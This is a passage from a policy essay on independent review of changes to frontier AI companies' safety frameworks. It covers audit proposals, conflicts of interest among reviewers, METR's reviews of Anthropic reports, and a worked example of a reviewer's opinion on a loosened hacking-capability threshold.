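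Karnofsky writes that he received private feedback on previews of version 3.0 and the documents published with it. He doesn't say who gave the feedback, how many of them worked outside Anthropic, or whether they were free to speak about it. He says many of their questions were about how Anthropic should present the change to different audiences.

People who review a draft privately can improve it, and they may be franker than they would be in public. But their involvement gives the public almost no assurance, because the company chooses whom to ask, and outsiders don't learn whether the reviewers objected or whether the company listened. The announcement could have looked the same even if eight of ten reviewers had opposed dropping the pause commitment.

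Anthropic could make previews more informative by naming the readers who agree to be named, giving the date of the draft each reader saw, and letting readers publish their objections. A dated draft held by an outsider would also help show when the company settled on the wording.

### Proposals for third-party review

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether both the framework and the company's use of it are good enough. Their paper is about compliance reviews and describes three approaches that differ in ambition.

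| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in each field |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
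| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist review would be worth little to an auditor of changes, since the company picks the moment and need not publish the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal from the research institute AVERI and many other organisations, goes further: auditors would test a company's practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor uses more private information and examines the whole company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels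 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

Homewood and colleagues suggest model releases and major incidents as triggers for a review, and Brundage and colleagues give similar examples. Neither proposal includes amendments, but both could accommodate them fairly easily. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. By that logic, a certificate of compliance with one version of a framework should lapse when the company loosens the framework.

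Homewood and colleagues also suggest turning each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can test. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become a quarterly review of the threat model and two named staff members who monitor the case. After an amendment, a reviewer could go through last year's list and see which controls the company no longer needed.

### Objections to outside review

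Few organisations are qualified to review amendments. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for compliance work but poorly for knowledge of advanced AI, and evaluation firms the other way round. Dividing the questions among reviewers would help, because a law firm can establish when a board saw a test result without understanding the biology in it. The scarcest experts are needed only to judge how an amendment affects protection.

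The shortage also makes independent review harder. METR has done most of the published reviews discussed here, and it helped Karnofsky develop this kind of framework in 2023. Its criticism of the February report suggests it can be candid with a company it knows well. But if METR judged whether a new framework was as good as the old one, it would have a stake in its own ideas, so another organisation should share that work.

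Reviewers may also depend on the company for money. Auditors like to keep large clients, and a small firm with one very large client has the most to lose. Anthropic excludes organisations and individual reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and individuals with close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky raises the subtler problem that Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors.

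A reviewer that takes no money from the company still depends on it for access, which the company can refuse next time. A fixed appointment of several years would reduce this pressure, as would making review normal across the industry. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than earlier reviews had involved.

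Reviewers can gradually become co-authors, and a reviewer who has suggested half the changes to a text will find it hard to condemn the result. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, METR (2025) and the company exchanged drafts, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. In 2026, METR addressed this problem by publishing two reviews of the February report, one of the original text and one that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. It had earlier reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report in the same way and listed how its reviews differed. A reviewer of amendments could do the same, and should not certify wording that it had proposed.

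Karnofsky worries that a company has little recourse against an unfair reviewer. This is a good reason to begin with the list of changes, because both versions of the framework are largely public and anyone could correct a mistaken reviewer. For the other questions, the company could have a fixed period to correct factual errors and could publish a reply.

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic should ideally require reviews at a lower threshold than it does, and attributes the choice partly to lack of time. He also expects that promising future reviews will encourage potential reviewers to prepare. Williams and Freund make a similar point, but they want Anthropic to do more now to help create review organisations, for instance by committing to work with them.

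METR's official review of the February report took 63 days, from its start on 6 March to publication on 8 May, and Anthropic revised its policy twice in that time. A typical amendment is much shorter than a Risk Report, so an outsider could probably review one within a 60-day notice period, but a complete rewrite of the policy might take longer.

### A sample opinion

Suppose a company's framework has a limit for hacking ability, based on 40 test tasks. Under the old version, a model exceeds the limit if it solves at least 10 tasks with five tries at each. The new version allows one try per task and lowers the limit to 6 tasks. The company lists both changes, and says that single tries are standard practice and the lower limit makes up for them.

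An engineer proposed the amendment on 3 March. On 9 April, the company's new model solved 16 tasks when given five tries, and an average of 4 when given one. The board approved the amendment on 14 April, and it took effect on 20 April. Under the old version of the framework, only a small security team could use a model over the limit, but 300 engineers kept their access throughout.

| Question | Reviewer's opinion | Evidence |
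|---|---|---|
| Is the list of changes complete? | No. The company also dropped a promise to repeat the tests after major updates | Both texts |
| Is the account of the process and dates true? | Yes, as far as the records show. The proposal came before the test, but the directors knew the result when they voted | Emails, board papers, interviews |
| Did the company comply until the change? | No. It broke the access rule for 11 days | Test results, access logs |
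| Is the new version at least as protective? | No, because attackers can usually try more than once | Test results, calculation |

A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 40 tasks on each try will solve about 16 of them in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%), but only 4 in one try. This puts it well over the old limit and under the new one. A model that solves the same 7 tasks every time is under the old limit and over the new one. The amendment is stricter on reliable models and looser on erratic ones, and an erratic model is still useful to an attacker who is willing to retry.

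If the company had asked only about the process, it could have announced that an outside reviewer had confirmed its account. Reviewers should therefore list all four questions in each opinion and state which ones they didn't examine.

The reviewer relied on records the company supplied and could not rule out unrecorded conversations. Staff had been using an early version of the model since February, so the engineer may have guessed in March how it would score. The reviewer could report that a board paper put the delay under the old limit at ten weeks, but could not certify whether the directors would have approved the amendment without that delay.
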